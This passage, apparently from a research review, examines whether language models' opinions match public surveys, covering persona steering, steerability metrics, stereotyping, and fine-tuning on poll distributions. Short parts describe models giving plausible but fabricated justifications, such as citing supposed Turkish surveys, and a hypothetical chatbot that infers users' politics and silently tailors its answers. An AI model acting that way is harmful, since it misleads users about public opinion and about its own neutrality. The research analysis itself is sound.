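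Much of this accuracy came from the national result. On a larger set of opinion surveys, just repeating the national figure for every group gave an error of 0.072. Imam also founded the company that sells the rival model in the comparison. Other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly because Imam doesn't name the survey sources.

Models did much worse at group differences when *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, answer as individual personas. None got the direction of the difference right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. The questions and groups also differed from Imam's, so the method alone may not explain the gap.

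Prediction errors can also favour one side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. The polls showed a nearly even split between favourable and unfavourable views of Kamala Harris, but many models put the favourable share at 60–80% or more. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller, at 5–10%, and changed direction depending on the poll.

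The researchers interpret these results as the models' beliefs about the public, not their own preferences, and suggest that skewed training data may be responsible. That distinction matters less if neutrality means reporting public opinion accurately, because a chatbot that told users that 70% of Americans viewed Harris favourably would help one candidate without expressing an opinion of its own.

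## Steering a model toward a group by prompting

A chatbot whose default answers resemble those of Americans might still answer as Turks do if a user asks it to. Researchers call this steerability, and they can test it by adding a few words to the prompt. If steering worked well, a company wouldn't need one default that suits every country, because the prompt could name the population to match.

### How the prompts work

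Santurkar and colleagues tried three persona prompts on the models in OpinionQA. Durmus and colleagues named a country or changed the language, and Meister and colleagues added real survey results. The table shows what each method gives the model.

| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Earlier survey answer | Pew's multiple-choice question about party, already answered "Democrat", and then the new question |
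| Short biography | A question about the person's politics with an answer in free text, and then the new question |
| Instruction to pretend | An instruction to pretend to be a Democrat, and then the new question |
| Country | "How would someone from Russia answer the following question", and then the new question |
| Language | The new question in Russian, with no mention of Russia |
| Real examples | The name of the group, its actual percentages on five similar questions, and then the new question |

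An instruction to pretend to be a Democrat calls for one person's answer, while the country prompt calls for a judgement about other people. Durmus and colleagues' version also begins the model's reply with "my answer would be", so it mixes a prediction about Russians with a first-person statement. The researchers compare the result with a whole distribution of opinion, although neither prompt instructs the model to give one.

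A model guessing one person's answer will be right most often if it always picks the group's most common answer. If 60% of a group supports a policy, guessing "support" every time is right in 60% of cases. Guessing "support" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40% of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model can therefore follow a persona prompt sensibly and still fail to match the group's distribution of answers.

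### OpinionQA's steerability score

To measure steerability, Santurkar and colleagues calculate

S = (1/|Q|) Σ max_c A(D_m(q; c), D_G(q))

Here Q is the set of questions, D_m(q; c) is the model's opinion distribution on question q after persona prompt c, and D_G(q) is the group's distribution. A is OpinionQA's usual score for a single question, from 0 to 1. The formula takes the highest score among the three persona prompts on each question, then averages those scores over the questions.

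Using the best of three prompts for each question raises the model's score. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and the three prompts produce 80%, 50% and 65% support. Their scores are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so the question is scored as 0.95 rather than the average of 0.88. The default answer is scored on only one attempt. Someone using the chatbot also couldn't tell which prompt was best without already knowing how the group had answered. The formula suits a study of whether some prompt can bring the model close to a group, but it overstates how close any one prompt will bring it.

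Santurkar and colleagues applied the formula to 22 groups, including Republicans, Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes under $30,000. They used 500 OpinionQA questions on which the groups often disagree. These are some of the scores after steering.

| Target group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.773 |
| Conservatives | 0.845 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
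| Atheists | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.756 |
| Protestants | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| Less than high school | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| College graduates | 0.853 | 0.814 | 0.742 |

Most models moved modestly closer to the groups, but no model's gaps between groups disappeared. The base model davinci's scores ranged from 0.807 for atheists to 0.877 for people who hadn't finished high school. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest gaps, with scores between 0.795 for Muslims and 0.828 for Asian Americans. In most cases a model improved by about the same factor for every group, so the groups it had matched badly before steering still had lower scores afterwards.

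Such an even improvement might have little to do with the groups. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, Santurkar and colleagues added only a general instruction to read the question carefully and select one option. Davinci's score rose by 0.04 to 0.05 for every age group, though the instruction named no group. Text-davinci-002's score rose by less than 0.01.

Some of davinci's apparent steerability could therefore come from better handling of the multiple-choice format. The persona prompt with an earlier survey answer seems especially likely to have this effect, since it shows the model a completed multiple-choice question. A fairer comparison would use a control prompt of the same form with no information about the person's identity, such as an answered question about the day of the week.

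### Testing for a real improvement

Steering toward a group g is an improvement only if it reduces the distance to that group:

Δ_g = D(default, group) − D(steered, group)

D can be any distance used to compare a model with a poll. Δ_g is positive if the prompt moved the model closer to the group and negative if it moved the model further away.

How far the answers moved is a different quantity, M = D(default, steered). Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance all obey the triangle inequality (going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter), which gives

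−M ≤ Δ_g ≤ M

Prompting can only bring a model closer to a group if it changes the model's answers, but a change of 70 points may leave the model 70 points closer to the group, 70 points further away or anywhere in between. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point when they judge steering by whether the answer is faithful to the requested perspective. They also warn that a model can respond to a demographic prompt by relying on stereotypes.

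For example, when Durmus and colleagues asked the Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer the question about sex between unmarried adults, its probability for "morally unacceptable" rose from a default of 0.8% to 73.9%. About 31% of Russian survey respondents chose that answer.

The model moved in the right direction and went much too far. If the other answers count together as one, its error was about 0.30 by default and 0.43 after steering, so

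Δ_Russia ≈ 0.30 − 0.43 = −0.13

The model moved by 73 points and ended 13 points further from the Russian figure than when it started. Any figure between 1% and 61% would have been an improvement. The steered model also gave a probability of only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", the most common answer among Russians, chosen by 42.1%.

In its written explanation, the model attributed the answer to Russians' conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. But Americans in the poll had chosen "morally unacceptable" about as often as Russians, so there was almost no national difference on this answer to explain. Someone who hadn't seen the poll might still find the explanation convincing.

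This failure is easy to miss in the average. Across all the questions, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, including when that country was Russia or China. The average Δ_g can be positive even when steering made the match worse on many questions, so a study should report the number of those questions as well as the average.

Durmus and colleagues found other questions on which the model's answer changed without becoming more representative. One was whether most people are better off in a free market, even though some are rich and some are poor. The model chose "mostly agree" by default but "mostly disagree" when it answered for Turkey, although most Turkish respondents had agreed. It cited surveys and opinions it had supposedly seen from Turkish citizens.

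Another question was whether the US government respects its people's personal freedoms. The model switched from yes to no when prompted to answer as someone from China, and gave several reasons, including government propaganda and real violations of civil liberties in the United States. Its answers still came no closer to those of Chinese respondents. The explanation included a caveat that not every Chinese citizen would answer this way, but such a caveat doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

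Even a positive Δ_g doesn't prove that the model has any information about the group. Suppose a model supports a policy 99% of the time by default, while 60% of one group and 40% of another support it. Any prompt that lowers the model's support to 70% by making it less certain will reduce its error from 39 points to 10 for the first group and from 59 to 30 for the second. Δ_g is 29 points for both groups, even though the model gives the same answers for each.

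Researchers can rule this out by swapping the groups. A prompt that names Republicans should bring the model's answers closer to those of Republicans than a prompt that names Democrats does. Researchers can also compare the difference between the two steered distributions with the real difference between the groups. In the example, the model shows no difference between two groups that are 20 points apart. In the Russian case, the model probably had the opposite problem.

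### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a prompt steers a model toward a group much less than naming a country does. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the weaker effect, because native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5.

When asked the questions in Russian, the model still answered more like people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than like Russians. This is consistent with Weeber and colleagues' finding that models' overall political stance hardly differed between Western languages.

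Naming a country in the prompt and writing the prompt in that country's language can produce different answers. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question about whether people should be able to make public statements that call for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent them. The model's answer favored government prevention when they asked how someone from Turkey would respond, but free speech when they asked the question in Turkish. In the survey, 57% of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to prevent such statements, so only the country prompt produced the majority answer.

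In the Turkish version, the question is what "you" think, so little in it prompts the model to report what Turks think. The model gives its default answer in Turkish, much as an American who had learned the language might. Someone who wants local opinion has to ask for it, and a company can't assume that translating a chatbot will adapt its politics to the new country.

### Prompts that include real survey data

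Persona prompts rely on what the model has already learned about a group, but a prompt can also show how the group answered other questions. Meister and colleagues gave models a group's name and its real answer percentages on the five most similar questions in the data, then asked for the group's answers to a new question. They compared this with a plain persona prompt, such as a request to simulate an answer "from a group of Democrats".

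They tested five models on three sets of questions. The first was 100 questions sampled from the 500 that Santurkar and colleagues had used for steering, and the second came from GlobalOpinionQA. For the third, 346 people each read summaries of 26 books and rated how likely they were to read each book.

When the models wrote sequences of simulated answers, the real examples significantly improved accuracy for every model except GPT-3.5. The examples also helped crowd workers who did the same task. Both the models and the workers evidently lacked information that five earlier results could supply.

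The method works best where the pollster already has data on closely related questions. If the prompt includes a group's views on background checks for gun buyers, a model may do well on a question about gun licences by mostly copying the percentages. A useful baseline is to copy the percentages directly from the most similar question. If the model's predictions are no more accurate than that, what it learned about the group in training adds nothing. For a new issue, such as a war that has just begun, the most similar questions may not be very similar, and including their answers could make the predictions less accurate.

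If a chatbot answers as Turks do only when its prompt includes Turkish survey results, the match doesn't show that its default answers are fair to Turks. To rely on this method, the company would also have to find suitable polls for every question users might ask and keep them up to date.

Both methods worked less well on the books than on OpinionQA's questions. Party affiliation predicts someone's view of gun control much better than it predicts whether they will read a particular novel. A model that changes its answers as much for novels as for gun control is probably exaggerating how much the parties differ in what they read.

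### Stereotypes

The book ratings show such exaggeration. Democrats who rated the books answered "very likely to read" 12% of the time and "very unlikely to read" 33% of the time. When Meister and colleagues prompted models to answer as Democrats, the models on average chose "very likely" 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time. Adding the real examples reduced the error considerably.

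Part of the error is that the group's average was too high, so making the answers more varied wouldn't be enough to correct it. The prompt apparently led the model to associate Democrats with keen reading. A test limited to political questions would miss this error. Meister and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each group to help catch such stereotypes.

More detail about a person can also make the model less accurate. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models reproduce real people's choices between pairs of policy proposals. They used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, who volunteered online and weren't a representative sample. For each person, the model received their age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and chose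 one proposal from each pair.

In the main Chilean test, the best of 27 combinations of model and temperature agreed with the real person on 57.1% of choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the researchers removed the left-right position from the prompt for three of the models, agreement with the Chilean participants rose slightly in all six comparisons.

The models had used the information, but too strongly, so the simulated voters were much more predictably partisan than the people they were supposed to represent. A statistical classifier given each person's choices and basic demographic facts correctly told left from right for 92.5% of the people simulated by one model, Qwen3-32B, but for only 67.4% of the real people.

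Part of the problem was the wording of the original prompt, which gave each person's position as a number without saying which end of the scale was the left. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends, Qwen3-32B changed 28.1% of its Chilean choices, but its agreement with the real people rose by only 4.2 percentage points. Since every choice had two options, about 16% of all choices must have changed from wrong to right and about 12% from right to wrong.

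The labels corrected a serious error for Chile. Without them, the simulated left and right tended to divide over proposals in the opposite direction from real voters (a correlation of −0.44). With them, the correlation was 0.41. For France and Brazil, agreement improved when the two proposals appeared in one order but fell when the order was reversed. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had chosen this model and this change after seeing the earlier results, so the experiment shows that wording can matter a great deal but not how much it matters in general.

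### Lost variety within groups

A steered model can get a group's average right and still make its members too similar. To measure this, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted a two-dimensional map to real people's choices, with a position for each person and each proposal. They fitted a second map to the model's choices and aligned the two using the positions of the proposals, so that they could compare how widely the real and simulated people were spread.

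In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the real people's. Variance is a squared quantity, so even at the highest figure, simulated people were typically about a third as far from the centre as real people. The mapping method starts from random values, but repeating it with 30 different starting points did not change the conclusion.

Some of this loss of variety was inevitable. The prompt contained only three facts about each person, and in many of the tests the model ran at temperature 0, so it would give the same answer to the same pair for any two people who shared an age, sex and politics. Real people who share those traits still disagree, for reasons such as their jobs, families and experiences. A richer description might restore some of the variety, but a survey-matching prompt usually contains even less, often just the name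 of a country or party.

Clearer labels didn't solve this problem either. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, the clearer labels corrected the direction of the political divide but cut the simulated variance from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure. With the same ordering, they raised the variance in France and Brazil, but it stayed far below the human level. A prompt can therefore make a model more accurate about how groups differ but less accurate about how people within a group differ.

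Earlier studies that Fuentes-Jofre and Candia review had similar findings. Simulated surveys have produced plausible averages with too little variation around them, and prompting a model with an identity has made members of a demographic group seem more alike than they are. Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily help, because it spreads answers across all the listed options, including ones that hardly anyone in the group would choose. The reviewed studies also suggest that simulations may be less accurate outside the United States, so a persona prompt that works for American Democrats needs testing before anyone uses it for Turkish voters.

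### Serving a user and rebuilding a population

How much the flattening matters depends on why someone is steering the model. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between following a requested viewpoint and reproducing how views are distributed in a population. They illustrate the difference with a city considering more car-free streets. A user might ask for a response that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. The response succeeds if it explains that priority and follows it consistently. Matching a population would mean giving each of three positions as often as residents hold it, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

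Like the first user, a student who asks for the conservative case against a gun law wants a strong version of one argument, and it doesn't matter much that some conservatives support the law. Asking conservatives whether they recognise the argument as theirs would test the response better than a poll would. Stereotypes still do harm, since a student who asked about Russian views on sex before marriage would have been misled about what most Russians think.

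Rebuilding a population is much more demanding. A developer could steer the model toward each group in turn and combine the answers according to the groups' shares of the population. Suppose one group makes up 60% of a country and 60% of its members support a policy, while only 30% of the other group do. Real support is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%

If the steered model always gives each group's majority answer, the combined figure is

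0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%

The weights are correct and the model has identified both majorities, but the result is still majority support for a policy that most people don't support. To avoid this, a developer would need the right spread of answers within every group, and persona prompts have been worst at reproducing that spread.

The two purposes can also become mixed up in a product. A company could add a country prompt to the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, so that users in Russia got steered answers without asking for them. If the company had done this with the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, and the model had answered according to its probabilities, it would have told about 74% of Russian users who asked about sex between unmarried adults that it is morally unacceptable. Without the prompt, the share given that answer would have been closer to the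 share of Russians who hold that view.

A chatbot might also infer a user's politics from a remark about church or a favourite news channel and tailor its answers to match. Santurkar and colleagues warn that steerability could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. If a chatbot gives a conservative answer because it has inferred that the user is conservative, and doesn't say so, the user may mistake the answer for a neutral one, whereas a user who asks for the conservative view knows that the answer presents one side.

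## Training a model to match survey distributions

Persona prompts, which leave a model's parameters unchanged, have been poor at reproducing the disagreement within a group. A developer can instead train the model on survey results. Several research teams have tried this, and their models predict polls much better than prompted models do. It is less clear that this training makes a chatbot's ordinary answers more representative.

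### Why ordinary post-training narrows the answers

Suppose 70% of people give answer A to a question and 30% give answer B. A base model learns by predicting text that people have written, and its training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. A model that gives A 99% of the time has a loss of

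−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39

A model that gives A 70% of the time has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. Nearly all of the first model's loss comes from the people who answered B, because it gave their answer a probability of only 1%.

Training on human ratings has a different objective. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and each response earns a reward equal to the share of raters who prefer it. A model that gives A with probability p then earns an average reward of

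0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until the model always answers A. The two objectives therefore rank the same models in nearly opposite orders.

| Model's answers (A/B) | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.580 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.500 |

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, which preserves some variety. If β is the strength of the penalty and r(y) is the reward, the best the model can do is to make its probabilities proportional to

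Q_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the model starts with a 70/30 split, it gives A about 78% of the time after training with β = 1, and 99.2% of the time with β = 0.1. Real reward models are more complicated, but a weak penalty can still turn a modest preference among raters into near-certainty in the model.

Sorensen and colleagues similarly expect base training to reproduce the opinions of internet users in roughly the right proportions, and see no reason why later training should preserve them. To test this, they compared base models with post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA. With post-training, the Jensen–Shannon distance from American opinion rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. The results for Japan and Germany were similar.

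The size of the change depended on the training. The original LLaMA was at 0.38, and two post-trained models built on it were at 0.41 (Alpaca) and 0.52 (Tulu). GPT-3 barely changed on American opinion, and on a personality questionnaire its later version was closer to people than the earlier one. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the earlier version was the later one's base model.

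The base models weren't especially representative either. American and Japanese opinion were 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from American opinion. Some of the base models' advantage may also come from near-random answers, as with ada on OpinionQA.

These comparisons combine all the effects of post-training. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, isolated one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. They first trained small models on example dialogues whose opinions followed a country's poll results, and then applied DPO. The distance between American opinion and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia rose from 0.122 after the first stage to 0.352 after DPO.

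The preferred responses in the DPO pairs also followed the poll results, so the data included minority opinions. But pairs that favour A over B and pairs that favour B over A push the model in opposite directions, so it moves towards the opinion preferred in more pairs. During training, the model increasingly favoured the preferred response when it expressed the majority opinion. When the preferred response expressed the least common opinion, the model ranked it below the rejected one, and the gap grew.

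### Fine-tuning on survey shares

The most direct remedy is to use the survey-matching formula as the training target. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, give a model the description of a group, such as people living in the American South, and a survey question with lettered answers. They compare the model's probabilities for the letters with the group's real answers, and train it to reduce

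L = average of KL(P_group ‖ Q_model) over all questions and groups

KL is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. In the 70/30 example, it is 0.78 for the 99/1 model and 0 for the model that matches the survey. The researchers leave the original parameters fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones, a technique called LoRA.

Survey data wouldn't prevent the collapse onto one answer if the researchers used only each group's most popular answer as the target, as some earlier work did. In the example, the target would become 100% for A. The 99/1 model would have a loss of 0.01 and the 70/30 model a loss of 0.36, so training would push the model away from the real distribution.

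Suh and colleagues trained four base models on their SubPOP dataset, which contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups. They tested the models on 500 OpinionQA questions from polls that SubPOP's training data excluded. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. Uniform guessing scores 0.178.

| Model | Best prompt | After training on SubPOP |
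|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

These figures are a reduction of 32–40%, although the paper's summary gives 32–46%. The gains were about as large on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation conducts. Suh and colleagues resampled the human respondents and estimated that sampling error alone would produce an error of 0.031 on OpinionQA. The trained models' error was still about three times that unavoidable minimum.

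They also report how much of the avoidable error the training removed. For people over 65, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.195 to 0.115, and the limit for that group was 0.013:

(0.195 − 0.115) / (0.195 − 0.013) ≈ 44%

The average for the 22 groups in the training data was 46.7%, with little variation between them. Suh and colleagues think the variation was small because they gave every group the same number of examples. The training data didn't include any age groups, such as people over 65, and the average for those groups was 44.7%.

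Suh and colleagues also swapped the group named in the prompt to check that the model was using it. Among real people, opinions differ more between groups whose levels of education are further apart. Llama 2 7B didn't reproduce this pattern before this training but did afterward, even for levels of education not included in the training. This is much better evidence of steerability than a higher score alone.

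More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the dataset produced 72–78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from this trend that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. If all of that came from new questions, pollsters would have to ask roughly 80,000 of them.

### From American groups to countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method for countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They asked models how someone from a given country would answer a question from the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, again with a KL loss and LoRA, and kept other questions and countries for testing.

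One of the models was the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how similar its answers were to human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the Jensen–Shannon measure.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 |

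Predicting answers to new questions was harder than predicting answers from new countries. This is expected, because a model that has learned how 46 countries answered a question can do fairly well on another country by giving a typical answer. A chatbot company would also need the method most for new political issues, since polls already cover many of the old ones.

Cao and colleagues repeated the tests with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. Averaged over all the tests, the trained model's similarity was 0.823 with the right country and 0.786 with the wrong one, compared with 0.613 with the right country before training. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Most of the gain came from learning what survey results tend to look like, and the rest came from telling one country from another.

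The training made most of the models more sensitive to the country named in the prompt, but all of them still varied their answers less between countries than people do. Performance also depended somewhat on the order of the answer options. When the researchers shuffled them, similarity on familiar questions for the new African countries fell from 0.881 to 0.820.

The KL loss worked better than the alternatives. On the same test, training to reduce the Wasserstein distance gave 0.774, the Jensen–Shannon measure 0.790, and cross-entropy 0.809. The cross-entropy result is odd because, with the same survey shares as the target, cross-entropy differs from KL only by a constant. Cao and colleagues may have used a different target for it.

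Cao and colleagues also found that survey training can largely undo the narrowing from ordinary post-training, at least in this format. Before survey training, the base version of Llama 3 8B had an average similarity of 0.765, compared with 0.613 for the post-trained version. Afterwards, the base version reached 0.812 and the post-trained version 0.823. Even so, they caution against using any of these models to simulate surveys yet.

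### Adding to a model without changing it

Fine-tuning works best with a large collection of polls, which small groups rarely have. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) instead train a separate network and leave the language model unchanged. For each possible answer to a question, the network receives the language model's internal representation of the question and answer together. It also receives the share of a group that chose each answer to a few other questions, and it predicts the shares for the new question.

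The network learns this by training on many groups. In each round, it receives one group's results on a random selection of questions and predicts the rest. It can then adapt to a new group from 15 or 20 questions without further training. It scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on new American groups in OpinionQA, and 8.4% higher on new countries in GlobalOpinionQA. One of the methods compared, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to use the same kind of examples in its prompt, took about 4.7 times as long to train.

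The network scores answers but doesn't write them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scores as rewards for training a chatbot. But this could bring back the original problem of a chatbot giving only the majority answer, even if the network represents disagreement accurately. If the network correctly gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3, a chatbot that maximises its score will always answer A.

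In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) train smaller models on texts from particular communities and pair them with a large general model whose parameters stay unchanged. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes three ways of combining the models: the large model can summarise the smaller models' responses, choose one of them to follow, or combine their token probabilities into a single distribution. Only the third is meant to match survey distributions.

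When Suh and colleagues tested *Modular Pluralism* on OpinionQA, it missed the most popular answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But it reproduced the spread of answers poorly, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for uniform guessing. Suh and colleagues attribute this partly to the post-trained model that combines the results, which gives narrow answers.

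The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Feng and colleagues mainly built models of cultures and political perspectives, while the test used demographic groups. They acknowledge that it may be hard to collect enough text from each community and to account for people who belong to several. Texts mainly represent the people who write them, so even a good model of an online community could misrepresent its quieter members.

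### A good forecaster and a representative chatbot

Suh and colleagues designed their method to help pollsters test a survey before paying for respondents, and their results support that use. The results provide much less evidence about a chatbot's neutrality. The prompts in SubPOP name a group and list the possible answers, and the training adjusts the probabilities the model assigns to the letters that label those answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise usually doesn't name a group or list answers, and expects a few paragraphs rather than a letter.

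A model could learn that 70% of Americans support a higher minimum wage while its own answers hardly change. In tests by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini showed a similar gap between the percentages it stated and the answers it gave when role-playing individual people. Survey training improves a model's forecasts, but researchers would have to test separately whether it changes the model's own answers.

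The effect of this training on open-ended answers is hard to predict, because it changes how the model processes text and could affect other tasks too. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found that training GPT-4.1 on answers about economics shifted the politics of its answers about criminal justice. Training on poll results might make a chatbot's essays more balanced or move them in one political direction. Cao and colleagues leave this question open, saying that their study can't support a claim about less biased general-purpose models. Zhao and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice answers, and warn that matching a group's opinions could make a model less helpful or more harmful.

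The method that comes closest to training ordinary replies is Yao and colleagues' alternative to DPO, called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). The model first chooses an opinion, which they call a belief, and then writes a reply that expresses it. In their notation, the probability of reply y to question x is

p(y|x) = Σ_b p(b|x) × p(y|b, x)

where b is the belief. One part of the training uses a KL loss to make the beliefs match the poll. The other part applies DPO to the replies, but only after fixing the belief. A critical reply then counts as the better one when the model has chosen a critical belief, so people who disagree no longer pull the model in opposite directions.

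Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn GlobalOpinionQA questions into short dialogues. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, using Pythia and the even smaller GPT-2 Large. For Pythia, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's belief distribution and the polls was between 0.068 and 0.087 after GDPO, compared with 0.122 to 0.137 after ordinary training on the dialogues and 0.328 to 0.386 after DPO. GDPO also matched the spread of ratings best in a test on real Amazon film reviews.

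The replies were less successful than the beliefs. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found the chosen opinion in only 57–59% of Pythia's replies. This was higher than with DPO, but the model still often failed to express the opinion it had picked. Even if the beliefs matched a poll perfectly, the replies might not, and Yao and colleagues' scores don't include the distribution of opinions in the replies.

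Some of the test dialogues may also have been new wordings of questions the models had seen in training, because the researchers generated about 18,000 American dialogues for the smaller dataset from 469 survey questions. In one example, 56% of respondents thought the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change and 8% a "very bad job". GPT-2 Large, trained with GDPO, chose "very bad job" and wrote a harsh criticism of the EU. This shows that the model can express a minority view, but a single reply can't show that it does so about 8% of the time.

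To test transfer directly, researchers could collect a chatbot's open-ended answers before and after survey training, using new questions that don't mention a group. Human judges who didn't know which version wrote each answer could then sort the answers by opinion and compare both sets with a poll. The researchers would also need to check refusals, since a chatbot that used to explain both sides might start taking one.

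Suh, Cao, Zhao, Yao and their respective colleagues all trained research models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their results don't show how a commercial assistant would behave after the same training. A company could still connect a model like Suh and colleagues' to an ordinary chatbot, which would query it for an estimate whenever a user wanted to know what Americans think. The evidence on forecasting applies quite directly to that design, because the chatbot would report public opinion and wouldn't have to express opinions in the same proportions as the public.

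## What matching means in a single conversation

Even a model that matched every poll perfectly would give each user only one answer at a time. That answer depends on whether the developer adopts the proportional, majority or reporting reading of survey matching.

### A policy with 60% support

Suppose 60% of a country's adults support a policy and 40% oppose it. On the proportional reading, about six in ten users who ask for the chatbot's position are told it supports the policy, and about four in ten are told it opposes it. The answers match the poll on average, but each user hears only one side, and the answer doesn't reveal that the next user may hear the other.

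If the same user asks again in a new conversation, the probability of getting the opposite answer is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

People are much more consistent than a chatbot that draws its answers at random in proportion to a poll. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, analysed a study in which Americans answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart, and switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Random draws would switch that rarely only if about 96% of people agreed, though the comparison is rough because the questions divided people in different proportions. Most of the disagreement in a poll is between people who would each give the same answer again, but a proportional chatbot reproduces it by giving inconsistent answers itself.

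A company could avoid the contradictions by choosing an answer at random once for each user and storing it. Four in ten users would then hear opposition every time, without knowing that their answer had been chosen at random.

On the majority reading, the chatbot expresses support to every user. This removes the contradictions, but it also leaves out the view of the 40% who oppose the policy. The chatbot gives the same answer whether support is 51% or 95%. If support fell from 51% to 49%, it would start expressing opposition to every user, although only a net 2% of the public had changed sides. In a close case, sampling error alone could determine which answer everyone gets. Whether a chatbot should give only the majority's opinion, even when the poll is right, is a separate moral question.

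If matching means reporting the poll, every user hears that 60% support the policy and 40% oppose it, which they can check against the poll. But someone who wants to know whether the policy is a good idea gets percentages and no arguments. The developer can't get the arguments from the poll either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model that reproduces how often people give each answer may not have captured their reasons.

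### Refusals and having no view

A chatbot can also avoid taking a side by refusing to discuss the policy, or by saying it has no view and then explaining the issue.

A proportional chatbot would say it had no view only as often as respondents answered "don't know". On the majority reading, a chatbot could say it had no view only on questions where undecided people were the largest group. Only the reporting reading lets a chatbot have no view on any question, because the percentages it gives describe other people's positions. If survey matching is taken literally, a chatbot that always abstained would therefore count as extremely biased, although civil servants and newsreaders stay neutral in much the same way.

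### What the benchmarks score

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA score models on the proportional reading, because they compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options with the public's answers. The table applies OpinionQA's measure to the policy with 60% support.

| Behaviour | What each user hears | Chance that two conversations conflict | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Support or opposition | 48% | 1 |
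| Majority | Support | 0% | 0.6 |
| Reporting | 60% support, 40% oppose | 0% | Depends on the option it picks when forced |
| No view | No position | 0% | Leaves out refusals |

The score doesn't show which of these behaviours users get. A model that gives "support" a probability of 60% scores 1, but at temperature 0 it would answer "support" to every user.

The score can also be too harsh. A chatbot that tells every user about the 60–40 split still has to choose one answer in the test. If it always chooses "support", it scores 0.6, the same as a chatbot that urges every user to support the policy.

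Researchers can score the reporting reading from stated percentages, but comparing percentages doesn't show how a conversation develops. Wu and Bodhwani note that such comparisons can't establish whether users can correct the chatbot's mistaken assumptions about them or discover other views. They suggest studying real interactions to test this.

### Three popular proposals that conflict

Users ask about many policies, and answers that match public opinion on each one can make no sense together. Suppose a country's budget is only just balanced, so the government can't cut taxes, maintain spending and still balance the budget. If the public is split into three equal groups that each accept a different two of these proposals, every proposal has two-thirds support.

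| Group | Cut taxes | Keep spending | Balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
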